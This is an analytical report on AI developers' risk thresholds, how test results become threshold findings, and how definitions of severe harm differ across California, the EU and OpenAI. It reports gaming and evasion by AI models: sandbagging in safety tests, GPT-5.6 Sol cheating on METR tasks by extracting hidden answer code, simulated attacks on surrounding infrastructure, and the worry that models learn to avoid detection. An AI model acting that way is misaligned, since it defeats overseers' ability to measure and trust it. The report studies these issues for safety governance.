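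A small effect on each task could still matter, because the effects multiply across tasks. Suppose a project has four independent steps and a novice has a 40% chance of completing each. The chance of finishing is 0.4⁴, or 2.6%. If a model multiplies the chance at each step by 1.4, to 56%, the chance of finishing rises to 9.8%, nearly four times as high. If the multiplier is instead 0.74, the bottom of the interval, the chance of finishing falls to 0.8%.

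Suppose a developer treated the full sequence as a stand-in for making a weapon. Each wording would take something different from the same trial:

| Wording | Data that it makes relevant | What the trial shows |
|---|---|---|
| "Uniquely enable" (Meta, one route to Critical) | Whether anyone finished without a model | Not met, because about five people did |
| Enables novices to "create" a threat (OpenAI High) | The two completion rates | No sign of uplift, but the control group had the internet of 2025 |
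| "Significantly help" (Anthropic CB-1) | The completion rates and, arguably, success on single tasks | No sign of uplift on completion, a weak sign on single tasks |
| Additional expected harm (Google DeepMind) | The difference in completion, with estimates of *N* and *H* | −1.4 points, but the interval includes large increases in harm |
| "Functionally substitute" for scarce experts (Anthropic CB-2) | None of the results | Nothing, because the participants were novices |

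A threshold worded "uniquely enable" would not be met even if 60% of the model group had finished, because some people finished without a model. A threshold worded "significantly help" lets a developer choose between the results on single tasks, which support a finding of uplift, and those on the full sequence, which do not. Specifying in advance which outcome counts would remove that choice.

Narrowing the intervals would require a much larger trial. Researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 9.2% (a ratio of 1.4). Testing beginners on a shorter sequence with a higher success rate would be cheaper, but it would provide weaker evidence about a complete project.

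### Mythos 5 and the words of CB-2

In June 2026, Anthropic published a system card, or developer's testing report, for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic stated that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons and well-resourced teams.

The two statements are compatible because CB-2 requires more than significant help. A model must be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. A well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, must be able to use it in place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists to carry out the project "end-to-end". The project includes designing the agent, verifying that it works, formulating it and spreading it.

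Most other parts of the threshold can't explain the result. The people in Anthropic's statement about uplift are also well resourced, and the model also had no safeguards. The baseline, a world with only the best AI models of 2023, makes the threshold easier to cross than a present-day baseline would. "Novel" may explain some of the gap, because a model can help a well-resourced team with known weapons without helping it invent a new one. But even if all of the help concerned novel weapons, the model would still fall below CB-2 because of the words "functionally substitute" and "end-to-end".

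Suppose a team has a 10% chance of success alone, 25% with the model and 40% with a leading specialist. The model adds 15 percentage points and multiplies the team's chance by 2.5, which most people would call significant. But it adds only half of what the specialist would, so it is not a substitute. An ordinary uplift trial compares only two groups, one with the model and one without. To test for substitution, researchers would need a third group that works with a specialist, and adding more people to the first two groups would not make up for its absence.

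Setting the threshold this high is reasonable. Any model useful to scientists will give a well-funded team significant help with something, so a lower threshold might cover every good research assistant. Leading specialists are also scarce and hard to recruit, so a model that replaced them would remove a real obstacle. But the wording doesn't account for teams that already have a specialist. A model that halves the time such a team in a state weapons programme needs to build a working weapon is dangerous even if it replaces nobody.

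Anthropic adopted this wording two weeks before it published the finding. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier description focused on help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Anthropic regards the change as a clarification. Anthropic (2026) said it made the change "to better track the threat model of concern". A finding of significant uplift to well-resourced actors would have been harder to place below the threshold under the earlier description.

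Despite this finding, Anthropic introduced safeguards for both kinds of weapon. But a reader who learns only that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2 could conclude that it is of little use to a serious weapons programme, when Anthropic found the opposite.

Another developer's wording might have produced a different result. OpenAI's Critical level requires a model to "enable an expert" to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, and does not mention replacing anyone. Whether significant help is enough depends on how strictly one reads "enable". OpenAI would have a strong reason to read it strictly, because its framework says the company will halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

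### Whether a test measures the ability in the threshold

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A written driving exam measures knowledge of traffic rules well but has poor construct validity as a test of steering. Similarly, a model's score on biology questions may be an accurate measure of its knowledge but a poor measure of whether a novice could use the model to make something.

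Hong and colleagues ran their trial because of this gap. The best models were already outperforming experts on written tests of laboratory procedures, troubleshooting and biological knowledge. Those tests leave out the novice using the model, who may not know what to ask, may not recognise a wrong answer, or may understand the right one and still contaminate the sample. Few earlier studies had taken place in real laboratories, and most of those were short or had ten participants or fewer. In the trial, novices with language models did no better at finishing the sequence than those without, despite the models' strong results on written tests.

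The trial has its own validity problems. Its participants were volunteers, whereas a terrorist group might have more time and money and might practise getting good answers from a model. The Frontier Model Forum points out that making a weapon also requires dangerous materials and a laboratory, which information alone doesn't provide, so the trial's laboratory tasks cover only part of the route to a weapon. The models are now more than a year old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

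Some tests give better evidence that a model lacks a capability than that it has one. Meta's simple puzzles lack the layered defences and intrusion detection of a real company network, so solving them doesn't show that a model could attack one. But a model that can't solve them probably couldn't attack a real network either. Meta therefore treats a low score as evidence of low risk and a high score as a reason to run harder tests.

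A low score is misleading if the model could have done better, for example with better tools or more attempts. OpenAI's framework also lists sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a safety test than under real conditions. The framework says that testers should find a way around sandbagging or assume a cautious upper limit for the model's ability. A threshold for what a model can do therefore requires evidence that the testers tried hard to get the model's best performance, as well as a score.

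### Warning levels between thresholds

No developer can ethically test whether its model would help someone design, make and release a new biological weapon. It can test only parts of the work, such as planning an experiment or correcting a failed procedure. A threshold like CB-2 describes the whole project. Someone can therefore answer almost any worrying result by pointing to a step that nobody has tested, and the evidence may grow stronger for years without settling whether a model has crossed the threshold.

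One remedy is to keep the existing thresholds and add warning levels below them, each tied to a step that currently stops most people. A developer could announce in advance that it will add safeguards if a model halves the time a trained team needs for a certain step, or if experts have to correct fewer than one in ten of its plans. Researchers can measure both. Outsiders could then see what had triggered a safeguard, and the developer would find it harder to decide after the tests that the results were not serious.

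Some developers already have intermediate levels, but not all of them work this way. Google DeepMind has "alert thresholds" slightly below its main levels, which warn that a model may reach one before the next full assessment. In April 2026, it also added Tracked Capability Levels. The updated version of *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* by Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) says these should help the company spot less extreme risks sooner. The biological level covers attacks that could do "significant but not severe harm", and leaves the rest of the threshold much the same. A model that had mastered half the steps towards a pandemic weapon, but none of the steps towards a smaller attack, would not reach it. That model would reach a bottleneck level, which would reduce what the model has to be able to do rather than how much harm the attack could cause.

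The main technical objection is that removing one bottleneck may achieve little while another remains. Suppose a project has three independent steps, with success chances of 50%, 50% and 1%. The chance of completing it is 0.25%. A model that makes the first step certain doubles this to 0.5%, an increase of only a quarter of a percentage point. Because the effect is large as a ratio but tiny as a difference, a developer would have to say which measure it uses and choose its bottlenecks carefully. The objection is weaker for a pandemic weapon, since even a quarter of a percentage point may be too much if many groups try.

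Early warnings can also be false alarms. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In 2024, the company decided that the level it had chosen did not justify those safeguards, and turned it into a "checkpoint" that leads to more testing. If several triggers go off without any danger, people may stop taking them seriously. As the checkpoint suggests, a warning level can instead require more tests or modest safeguards and leave the most expensive measures to the main threshold. Anthropic says that earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards may be sensible for automated research.

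Fixed tests go out of date too. When Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, it argued that predefined tests may miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests change frequently. This is a reason to revise warning levels often, but each revision lets the developer move a level that its new model is about to reach. Google DeepMind's framework lets the company update an alert threshold that a model has reached, if the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the main level. That may be right in a particular case, but it weakens the advance commitment that makes a warning level useful. A developer could reduce this problem by applying any new level only to later models.

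Publication is harder because a detailed list of bottlenecks would show attackers which steps matter most. Meta withholds the individual steps of its threat scenarios while it works out how to balance transparency with security. Developers could publish the broad type of each warning level and the response to it, and show the details only to a government body or an independent reviewer. Outsiders would then know, for example, that a model had reached a warning level for laboratory work, without learning which procedure it had made easier.

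## How test results become a finding that a threshold is crossed

After choosing its tests, a developer still has to set a decision rule for how strong a result must be for a threshold to count as crossed. Results near a threshold are often ambiguous, and the finding can then depend more on the rule than on the results. The rule makes little difference when a model fails every test badly or passes them all easily.

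### Three successes in 20 attempts

Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards for any model that can complete a certain hacking task in more than 20% of attempts. Its testers run the task 20 times, and the model succeeds three times.

Three successes in 20 attempts is a rate of 15%, but 20 attempts are too few to establish the true rate. A model that succeeds 20% of the time in the long run would still score three or fewer in 41% of such tests. The exact 95% confidence interval, which expresses this uncertainty, runs from about 3% to 38%. A model whose true rate was at the lower end would have only a 2.5% chance of scoring three or more, and one at the upper end would have only a 2.5% chance of scoring three or fewer.

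The interval extends both above and below 20%, so the finding depends on what testers have to show. If they have to show that the model is dangerous, the whole interval must lie above 20%, so they report that the model has not crossed the threshold. If they have to show that it is safe, the whole interval must lie below 20%, so they report that they cannot rule out a crossing, and the developer adds the safeguards.

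A test of 20 attempts shows danger only if the model succeeds at least nine times, and safety only if it never succeeds. For any score from one to eight, the finding depends on who has the burden of proof. More attempts narrow the range of success rates that leave the question open. If the model succeeded in 45 of 300 attempts, also 15%, the interval would run from about 11% to just under 20%, and the testers would have shown safety.

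The burden of proof also affects how much testing a developer will want to do. Suppose the model's true success rate is 40%, twice the threshold. If testers must show danger and make only five attempts, they need at least four successes, and the model has a 9% chance of achieving that. With 100 attempts, they would detect the danger about 99% of the time. A developer that doesn't want to find danger can therefore test very little. If testers must show safety, testing very little doesn't help the developer, because even five failures in five attempts are compatible with a true rate of up to 52%.

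A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in test results. It doesn't allow for testers who used poor prompts or weak tools, which is why OpenAI's framework treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) warns that its 95% intervals can be too narrow even for chance variation. The company calculates them by repeatedly resampling the model's recorded attempts at each problem. If a model fails a problem four times out of four, every resample contains only failures, so the problem appears to add no uncertainty. An exact 95% interval for the model's success rate on that problem would run from 0% to about 60%.

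### The cost of a false alarm and of a miss

Let *p* be the probability that the model is above the threshold. If the developer wrongly treats the threshold as crossed, the false alarm causes a loss *C*, for example from a delayed release and safeguards that annoy legitimate users. If the developer wrongly treats the threshold as not crossed, the loss is *L*, the harm the safeguards would have prevented minus the burden they would have imposed.

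The expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × *C*, and the expected cost of not acting is *p* × *L*. Acting is cheaper when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the developer should act when *p* is above 50%. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, it should act when *p* is above 9%, and if a miss is 1,000 times as bad, when *p* is above 0.1%.

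To use the formula, the developer has to turn its test results into a probability, which requires an assumption about how likely each success rate was before the test. The table assumes that every rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely.

| Successes in 20 | Exact 95% interval | Probability that the true rate is above 20% | If danger must be shown | If safety must be shown | If a miss costs ten times as much |
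|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–17% | 0.9% | Not crossed | Ruled out | Not crossed |
| 1 | 0.1–25% | 6% | Not crossed | Not ruled out | Not crossed |
| 3 | 3–38% | 37% | Not crossed | Not ruled out | Treat as crossed |
| 9 | 23–68% | 99.6% | Crossed | Not ruled out | Treat as crossed |

After three successes, the developer should act if it thinks a miss is more than 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm. Few people would set the ratio lower when the danger is a major cyberattack.

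The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* applies this reasoning to deciding which models to investigate further. According to the report, developers may choose to include too many models because missing a harmful capability has worse consequences than running extra tests. But *C* depends on the response. More testing takes weeks of staff time, while a company that halts development could lose its market position. The same 5% probability could justify further tests and monitoring without justifying a halt, so a single cut-off for every response would be either too cautious or too lax.

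The value of *p* at which to act also depends on whose costs go into the formula. Suppose a false alarm would cost $100 million and a miss $10 billion. Society should act once *p* exceeds 1%. A developer that counted only the 5% of the loss from a miss that it expected to bear would wait until *p* reached 17%. After one success in 20, with *p* at 6%, the developer would still wait when society should act.

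### Inductive risk

Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal toxin than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Similarly, nobody can choose a cut-off for *p* without weighing *C* against *L*, however much testing they do.

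The standard reply is Richard Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), which argues that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and leave the decision to those who must act on it. A developer that followed this advice would publish, for example, a 37% probability that its model was above the threshold, and a regulator could choose the cut-off.

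Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports 37%, he would say, must accept that the figure is 37% and decide how carefully to check it. Heather Douglas took the argument further in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), using studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists disagreed about which slides of rat liver showed tumours. Counting borderline slides as tumours raises more false alarms but misses fewer cancers, and any probability calculated from the counts depends on how those slides were classified.

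Publishing a probability, as Jeffrey advises, would still improve on current practice because outsiders could apply their own weights. The advice works best when the data are clear and a separate authority makes the decision. With AI models, the developer usually both assesses the evidence and makes the decision, and testers may disagree about what counts as a success.

### How OpenAI decides

Under OpenAI's framework, the company first runs automated tests on a model. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score, set in advance, that indicates the model may have reached a capability level. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, which can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for deeper investigation, such as expert testing or a laboratory study. The company's leadership can approve or reject the group's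 recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

A high score does not commit the group to any finding, because the framework also calls for "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. This is sensible when a test is faulty, but the framework doesn't specify how confident the group must be or which side has the burden of proof. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework specifies so little about the level of assurance that it "isn't much of a commitment".

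Other companies are no clearer. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Without a stated tolerance, outsiders can't work out how a company weighs a miss against a false alarm. The study assessed only companies' written commitments, so a company may be more rigorous in practice than its score suggests.

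### High as a precaution

The burden of proof has affected OpenAI's findings since 2025. In July 2025, the company treated ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and run programs, as High in biology, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Boaz Barak, who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards, even though the company could not be sure they were necessary.

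The test results were mixed. The agent correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. But it scored below the median expert's 42% on questions about correcting laboratory procedures. Seven outside experts thought it could significantly help graduate students and other researchers with laboratory experience, but they also found errors that could set back even a semi-experienced person by months.

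OpenAI's main argument was that small improvements accumulate. Its previous models were already close to the threshold, and each new one was only slightly better. The Frontier Model Forum describes comparing a new model with an earlier one that the developer has judged safe, and allows modest gains without in-depth testing when both are far from the threshold. This method can fail near the threshold. If five models in a row each improve by three percentage points, and no test can reliably detect a three-point change, a developer could clear all five and miss a total gain of 15 points. The Forum also warns that small gains are harder to interpret near a threshold.

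*Risky Business*, published by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. OpenAI used almost the same wording for its next main model, GPT-5.

In February 2026, OpenAI made its first precautionary finding of High in cybersecurity. It had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and identified three skills that all of them required: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a benchmark for each skill. GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming, was the first to pass all three.

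OpenAI considers passing all three benchmarks necessary but not sufficient for a model to be High. Like Meta's simple hacking puzzles, the benchmarks can therefore show that a model is below the threshold but not that it is above. By this reasoning, OpenAI's *GPT-5.2-Codex System Card* could state plainly that the preceding model did not reach High.

The two models may have differed very little. OpenAI said GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency. On the benchmark it associates with that skill, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and the newer model 90%. OpenAI ran each of the 34 challenges three times, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102, which chance could easily produce. OpenAI also weighed other evidence, including results from a simulated network, and may not have relied on this gap. But any cut-off between two such scores would separate models whose order might reverse if the test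 were repeated.

A dispute over the finding's consequences shows that a company can switch the burden of proof partway through a decision. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that in February, critics accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only when High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), and that the model had not demonstrated such autonomy.

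The framework's text is ambiguous on this point. Its description of the risk includes the words "in conjunction with", but the adjacent list of safeguards calls for protection against misalignment in large-scale internal use without mentioning autonomy. Even on OpenAI's reading, being unable to rule out danger was enough for cyber ability, whereas autonomy had to be demonstrated. Applying the cyber standard to autonomy would have required OpenAI to show that GPT-5.3-Codex could not work independently for long. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July reportedly worked independently for days.

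### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI announced its precautionary finding about Astra (later released as GPT-6 Astra) on 7 August 2026, while its tests were still preliminary. "Cannot rule out" is a weak statement on its own, because a developer can rule out little about a model it has hardly tested. In the earlier example, testers could not rule out a crossing after either one or eight successes in 20. Readers need to know whether the results were alarming or merely incomplete. OpenAI gave some indication by describing "significant advancements" in cybersecurity, but it published no scores that day.

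OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, although its framework prescribes a full halt for a Critical model without adequate safeguards. Whether the partial pause was enough depends on what safeguards a Critical model needs, which the framework had not specified. In 2025, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August.

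OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) is a rare public account of how precautions affect model development. OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. Automated monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covered. The company attributed the slowdown to both the Hugging Face breach and the evidence about Astra, so these figures overstate the effect of the Astra finding alone. After that finding, OpenAI extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, including uses outside training and tests.

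OpenAI went further on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), which states that the model meets the Critical threshold. This finding requires positive evidence. A model can qualify through the zero-day exploits described earlier, or by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the answers had been in Astra's training data. OpenAI therefore built a test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the part of a browser that runs a website's code. During this test, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. In sessions led by experts, it took control of a computer when a well-defended browser opened a file, and it gained full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account.

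This is strong evidence of exceptional skill, and much better evidence about real software than February's benchmarks, but it doesn't cover everything in the threshold. The published examples involve browser software and one operating system, while the threshold specifies "many" critical systems. OpenAI's summary also describes a model that works "without a person guiding each step", which is less demanding than the threshold's "without human intervention". The company may have had further evidence that it did not publish, or it may have judged that a model with these skills could do the same on other systems. That inference would be reasonable, and waiting for proof on many critical systems would be dangerous.

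| Date | Model | OpenAI's finding | Evidence that the wording needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent | Treated as High in biology as a precaution | Enough to make a crossing plausible |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High in cybersecurity as a precaution | A pass on every test of a necessary skill |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra | Cannot rule out Critical in cybersecurity | Results too strong, or too incomplete, to show that the model is below the threshold |
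| 1 September 2026 | Astra | Meets Critical in cybersecurity | Positive evidence for every part of at least one of the two conditions |

In the same announcement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, a finding that needs its own decision rule. One piece of evidence was a simulation modelled on the Hugging Face breach, in which GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of tests and Astra never did. A score of zero is more reassuring when it comes from more tests. Zero attempts in 20 tests is compatible with a true rate of up to 17%, and zero in 1,000 with a rate of up to 0.4%.

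### When AI does AI research

Several developers also have thresholds for models that speed up AI research, because new dangers could appear faster than people can prepare for them. Anthropic's test is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the rate of AI progress. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic found that this had not happened. That month, it also published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude "leads", under human supervision. The index was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February.

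The two statements are compatible because the index measures a share of work and the threshold measures speed. Suppose a project used to take 100 days, and Claude now does 26 days' worth of it instantly. People still need 74 days for the rest, so the project runs 1.35 times as fast. The result is the same if people do as much work as before and Claude's additional work makes up 26% of the new total. On these assumptions, Claude would have to lead half the work for speed to double, and more than half if its own part took any time.

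The index doesn't count Claude's help on work that researchers lead. If every researcher led their own work but finished it twice as fast with Claude's help, speed could double while the index stood at zero. Claude could also lead 80% of the work without doubling progress if most projects were waiting for computer chips. The index doesn't measure whether the work Claude leads is important. Anthropic also notes that it used its own models to make the ratings.

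A company could come to depend on Claude for most of its research, including decisions that its staff no longer fully understand, without crossing the threshold. The threshold is also hard to apply because it counts only progress attributable to AI. Anthropic has to estimate how fast it would have advanced without AI, while its staff and supply of chips were also changing. The index is easier to calculate and would show a rapid handover of work to AI sooner, so it would make a good warning before the threshold is reached.

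OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement requires faster progress than Anthropic's threshold. A model reaches it by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and sustaining that pace for several months. An AI that tripled a company's rate of progress would cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. At one generation every four weeks, a company would have about three new generations of models within three months. OpenAI calls this measure of speed a lagging indicator and offers a "superhuman research-scientist agent" as an alternative, leading indicator, but the phrase doesn't specify a test.

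### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Outside evaluators have tried to measure research ability more directly. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this length is how long a person would need for the task, not how long the model runs.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same way. METR counts a model as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The test result varied about 24-fold depending on how METR scored such attempts.

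| How METR scores cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can reliably measure |

Each of these scoring rules defines success differently, and Douglas's borderline slides raised the same difficulty. Scoring a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, which may be false, so it tends to underestimate ability. Scoring it as a success treats a stolen answer as finished work, although most real tasks have no hidden answer to steal. Discarding such attempts avoids both assumptions, but doing so removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years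 of full-time work.

The choice also affects how the model ranks against others. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says that a score of 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. A score of over 270 hours would put it far ahead of Opus 4.6. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

None of the time-horizon estimates records the cheating itself. A model that packages an exploit to expose a hidden test shows hacking skill and a willingness to break rules, which time horizons don't measure. METR reported this behaviour separately and found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring had caught similar incidents. If a later model cheated much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection.

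OpenAI makes a comparable choice about refusals. When a model declines to answer a dangerous biology question, testers can't tell whether it knew the answer, so OpenAI counts the refusal as a success when deciding whether the model has crossed a threshold. It would treat a model that answered 60% of the questions correctly and refused 30% as having scored 90%. Refusals therefore can't help show that a model is below the threshold. In one test, GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer to 30% of the questions, which made its published score appear to dip.

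METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. For an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had been able to cite an interval of 75 to 350 minutes to support a similar finding. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication, though METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result.

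The conclusion is probably correct, since a model that could fully automate AI research would likely stand out on other tests too. But an argument from the trend is weakest for a model that departs from it, and a direct measurement would have been most useful for detecting such a model.

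## How definitions of risk decide whose harm is considered

Developers set thresholds and run tests only for dangers that fit their definition of risk. Most definitions include a danger only if it could cause a minimum level of harm, called the severity floor, and if the kind of harm, or the way of causing it, is one the definition lists.

Suppose a false rumour written by a chatbot keeps 100,000 people from voting. The rumour could change who governs a country, but nobody dies or loses property. A definition that measures harm only in deaths and financial losses would exclude it.

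### Catastrophic risk in California

The floor in SB 53, which also applies to one category of critical safety incident, is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The California Legislature added that the harm must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
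- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up across separate incidents. If a chatbot's bad medical advice leads to 600 separate deaths in a year, the total is 12 times the minimum, but each death is its own incident. Bad medical advice is also not on the list, so even 600 deaths on one day might not count.

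The statute also excludes some risks. Information from a model doesn't count if people can find it in substantially similar form somewhere other than a foundation model, the broad class of general-purpose models that includes those behind chatbots. If two developers' foundation models both provide a weapon recipe that is available nowhere else, the recipe therefore counts for both developers. The statute also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, however many people it might harm.

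### Systemic risk in the EU

Under Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act, which the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) quotes, a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely through the companies and people who use general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. The impact can come from the models' reach or from their effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The Act sets no minimum number of deaths or dollars, and a threat to free expression can qualify even if it injures nobody.

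The Act instead requires the risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Read strictly, this excludes any harm that an old, cheap model could cause just as easily, however common the harm is. But the code's examples include false content and nonconsensual sexual images, which weaker models can also produce, so its drafters do not seem to have read the phrase that strictly.

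Developers who sign the EU code must always assess four specified risks: weapons, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that they are also expected to look for others. The code's suggestions include risks to public mental health, privacy, the environment and "non-human welfare", which could cover harm to animals, as well as concentration of power. In California, by contrast, harm to voters counts only if it also involves injury or property.

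### Severe harm at OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least 200 billion, its threshold is 40 times California's for people harmed and 200 times California's for damage. The first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, had a similar threshold for economic damage but referred only to severe harm or death of "many individuals".

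OpenAI tracks a capability and sets thresholds for it only if the related risk meets five criteria. The harm must be severe, there must be a plausible way for it to happen, and testers must be able to measure the capability. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that people could not already cause it at that scale or cost with tools such as those available in 2021. Finally, its effects must be immediate, or inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

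The criteria can exclude a danger for reasons unrelated to its size. A nuclear explosion would clearly exceed the severity floor, but in April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear and radiological weapons and moved them to its "Research Categories", for capabilities that need more study. It explained that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that the materials and expertise are hard to obtain.

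OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, sets a much lower threshold for "severe harm". It was written to comply with California's law and the EU code, and it applies the term to risks that include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Someone who reads that OpenAI found no risk of severe harm therefore needs to know which document the company applied.

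| Definition | Severity floor | What is on the list | Harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident | Help with weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes, evading control | Not listed |
| EU, systemic risk | "Significant impact" on the EU market | Health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, society as a whole | One of four specified risks |
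| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Dropped in April 2025 |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Listed, but without risk levels |

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

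OpenAI originally tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. When it removed persuasion in April 2025, it said that the framework covers only risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and that persuasion does not. It also argued that many of the problems need solutions at a "systemic or societal level", such as laws requiring labels that show where AI-generated content came from.

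OpenAI did not explain why persuasion could not cause severe harm. A campaign that talked enough people out of a vaccine could kill thousands. The criterion about immediate or irreparable effects may be harder to meet, since such a campaign would work slowly and health officials could respond to it. But OpenAI didn't make that argument in the framework, so outsiders can only guess at its reasoning.

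According to its announcement of the change, OpenAI now deals with persuasion through its Model Spec (its published rules for how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures restrict what customers do. OpenAI still studies how persuasive its models are, but no result would cross a threshold that obliges it to add safeguards.

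Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators rather than a core risk. The blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objected more strongly because OpenAI had not even made persuasion a Research Category. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, but its 1 September announcement about Astra still linked to the April 2025 update.

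### One persuasion result under four definitions

Suppose a controlled study finds that an AI model changes people's minds more often than expert debaters and raises more money for charity than professional fundraisers.

This result would matter most under the EU code. Signatories have to assess harmful manipulation, and the code lists the ability to persuade as a possible source of systemic risk. They can also use research that is not tied to a particular model to inform the assessment. A signatory that ignored the study would therefore have trouble defending its assessment.

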